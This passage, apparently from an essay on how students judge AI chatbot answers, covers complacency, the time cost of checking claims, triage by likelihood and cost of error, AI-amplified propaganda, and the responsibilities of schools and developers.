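If students kept the same habits with an AI system that was wrong only 5% of the time:

Longer text: 0.05 × 48.68 + 0.95 × 36.84 = 37.4%

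Short text: 0.05 × 55.88 + 0.95 × 19.12 = 21.0%

The gap between the groups grows from about five points to more than 16. At these rates, the longer text would reduce total mistakes only if more than 71% of the answers were wrong.

The total counts both kinds of mistake equally. If 5% of answers are wrong, the longer text leads students to accept about 0.4 fewer wrong answers and reject about 17 more right ones in every 100 answers. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about 47 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This could be true for the dose of a medicine, if a student who doubts the answer then spends two minutes looking it up, but it almost certainly isn't true for a history worksheet.

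These calculations are only illustrative because they use data from 36 students. The longer text could have increased wrongful rejections by anywhere from about 2 to 33 percentage points.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* reports 46 conversations in which students wrongly ignored correct suggestions and 13 or 14 in which they followed incorrect ones to a wrong answer. When most of the advice is good, students have many more chances to make the first kind of mistake.

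### Why people stop looking

The calculation also assumes that students would stay equally watchful as errors became rarer, which is unlikely. People overseeing a reliable machine tend to monitor it less closely and miss some of its failures, which automation researchers call "complacency". A student who finds no errors in 19 answers learns that checking is usually a waste of time, and may not check the twentieth.

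*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a computer system after hearing or seeing that it was accurate. Relying more on an accurate system is sensible, but it means that people are least likely to question errors when errors are rare.

Their own experiments resemble the situation of a student using a good chatbot. In one, undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant and saw the correct answer after each. For one group, the assistant was right about the first four. On the fifth, which participants had been unsure about from the start, it argued for a wrong answer with 24 of them. It shifted these students' confidence by 46.1 points, about as much as the 45.3 points for the group as a whole.

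A student gets far more than four good answers in a term, and 24 people is a small sample. The experiments give stronger evidence about feedback. When people saw the correct answers, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed bad advice at least as readily as good advice.

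Students who use chatbots for homework often get no feedback on individual answers, or get only a mark for the whole assignment a week later. A teacher could give faster feedback by having the class check 20 AI answers with one known error, letting students look things up, and going through the results straight away. Most practice exercises contain far more errors, so they don't prepare students for long runs of correct answers. Nobody seems to have tested the 20-answer exercise in schools, and students who know there is exactly one error will search harder than they would at home.

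### Twelve claims, 24 minutes

Suppose a chatbot's answer contains 12 factual claims and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all takes 24 minutes, probably longer than the student meant to spend on the question.

The same 24 minutes of checking finds fewer errors as AI gets more accurate. If half of the 12 claims are wrong, perfect checking finds six errors, or one every four minutes. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, it finds 0.6 errors on average, or one every 40 minutes. There is still a 46% chance that at least one claim is wrong, assuming that errors are independent, so skipping the check is risky too.

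Persuasive AI makes it harder for checking to keep pace because it produces more claims. The conversations in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study typically lasted 14 minutes. If each claim took two minutes to check, the AI's 37 claims would take 74 minutes.

Students therefore have to choose which claims to check, and should consider both how likely a claim is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. For example, an 18-year-old in Michigan might ask a chatbot about voting, both for a class project and in order to vote. In the October test, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

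| Claim in the answer | Likelihood of error | Cost of an error | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan became a state in 1837 | Low | A small mistake in the project | Skip it, or check it last |
| Citizens can vote at 18 | Very low | High | Skip it, since the student has other reasons to believe it |
| The last day to register online | Higher, because rules change | Possibly a lost vote | Check it with the state's election office |
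| A quotation from a candidate | Higher | A false quotation in the project | Find the original, or leave it out |

The 2026 tests help somewhat in judging which answers are likely to be wrong. Forum AI found accuracy problems in 44% of answers about breaking news and 26% on topics that don't go out of date, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, and the chatbots attributed quotations to the wrong public figures hundreds of times. DeepSeek's model gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers in the June test. Anything recent, local or in quotation marks therefore deserves more suspicion than a textbook fact. The links under an answer are less useful, because de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the sources a model cited and how accurate it was.

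Students can also save time by checking several claims at once. The election office's page probably has the deadline, the accepted forms of identification and the ways to register. Students who read it can also see what the chatbot left out, which matters because incomplete answers were more common than wrong ones in the June test.

### When the web is AI-written too

Some checks, such as looking for glitches or an odd tone, work only while AI output has noticeable flaws. Searching for invented references also becomes less useful as chatbots cite more real ones. Subject knowledge helps students check only topics they understand. By contrast, substituting a value into an equation to check an answer works however well the AI writes. So do source tracing and lateral reading, if the student can find evidence that doesn't come from the same AI system or from pages that copied one another.

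Checking is getting harder. Pro-Kremlin websites, for example, now use AI to publish more articles, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

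A student who checks a chatbot's answer by reading only a search engine's summary may therefore be swapping a better source for a worse one. But Google's summaries corrected most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most. Google objected that the questions were not typical of normal use, which is fair, since people don't often ask about obscure propaganda. Still, such questions are a good test of what happens when the web contains little reliable information. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

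One of the test questions asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta's chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but someone had made a video imitating *Le Point*, which pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread. A student who looked for the report on *Le Point*'s own website would not find it, even if many other pages repeated the claim.

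The chatbot mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Students who stop reading early will miss such warnings.

Checking a claim depends on somebody having investigated it. Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve AI answers when they are included in training data, so chatbots and students rely on the same reporters. If no reporter, official or scholar has looked into a claim, more searching will only turn up more copies of it, and the student should write that the claim is unconfirmed.

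### Willpower, surroundings and developers

In *Moving Beyond Willpower*, an article for academic librarians, Goodsett (2026) argues that SIFT and lateral reading rely too much on self-control. Students have to notice each doubtful claim, stop and do extra work, often while resisting their own biases and their loyalty to an influencer they feel they know.

Goodsett proposes that students change how they get information so that they meet fewer doubtful claims. They would choose reliable news sources in advance, learn why an algorithm shows them a particular post, and spend less time on social media. The proposal draws on research into habits, including a study in which students who put distractions such as their phones in another room did better at studying than those who tried to resist them.

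Students save time by starting with reliable sources, because a good encyclopedia leaves them less to check than a random video. Goodsett also cites evidence that tips for finding reliable news improve discernment and raise trust in traditional media.

Goodsett's case is weakened by the fact that the phone study was about studying rather than judging information, and Goodsett reports no trial of the full proposal. Giving up a favourite app also takes willpower, though perhaps only once instead of several times a day. The plan suits social media better than chatbots. Students can replace a feed with a newspaper whose record they know, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question, so nobody can vet its answers in advance. Goodsett accepts that fact-checking skills are valuable and that librarians could teach the new habits alongside them.

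Schools can change some of the conditions that affect whether students check AI-generated content. If a teacher puts a link to the library's database at the top of an assignment and gives marks for tracing sources, students need less willpower to check.

Others would put more of the responsibility on AI companies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy AI. Developers' choices do affect accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. On the same English voting questions in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. De la Fuente and colleagues want policymakers to encourage transparency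 and independent testing, which would at least let schools see which systems make more errors.

A legal duty to be accurate would be harder to write. Errors appeared in 12% to 36% of answers in the election tests, depending partly on what counted as an error, so a company could dispute almost any limit. Costello and colleagues present their instruction to use only accurate arguments as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse. Rules for large companies would also not cover people who run their own models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by training it to pick the most convincing replies.

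Developers are best placed to fix errors that affect everyone. In the June test, Meta's model twice gave the date of the midterm elections as 4 November 2026, a day late. One correction by Meta would protect all its users. But Meta can't know that a physics teacher told the class to use 10 for the strength of gravity instead of 9.8, or that the chatbot wrote about consequences when the essay question was about causes. Students have to check those things themselves, however accurate the chatbot becomes.
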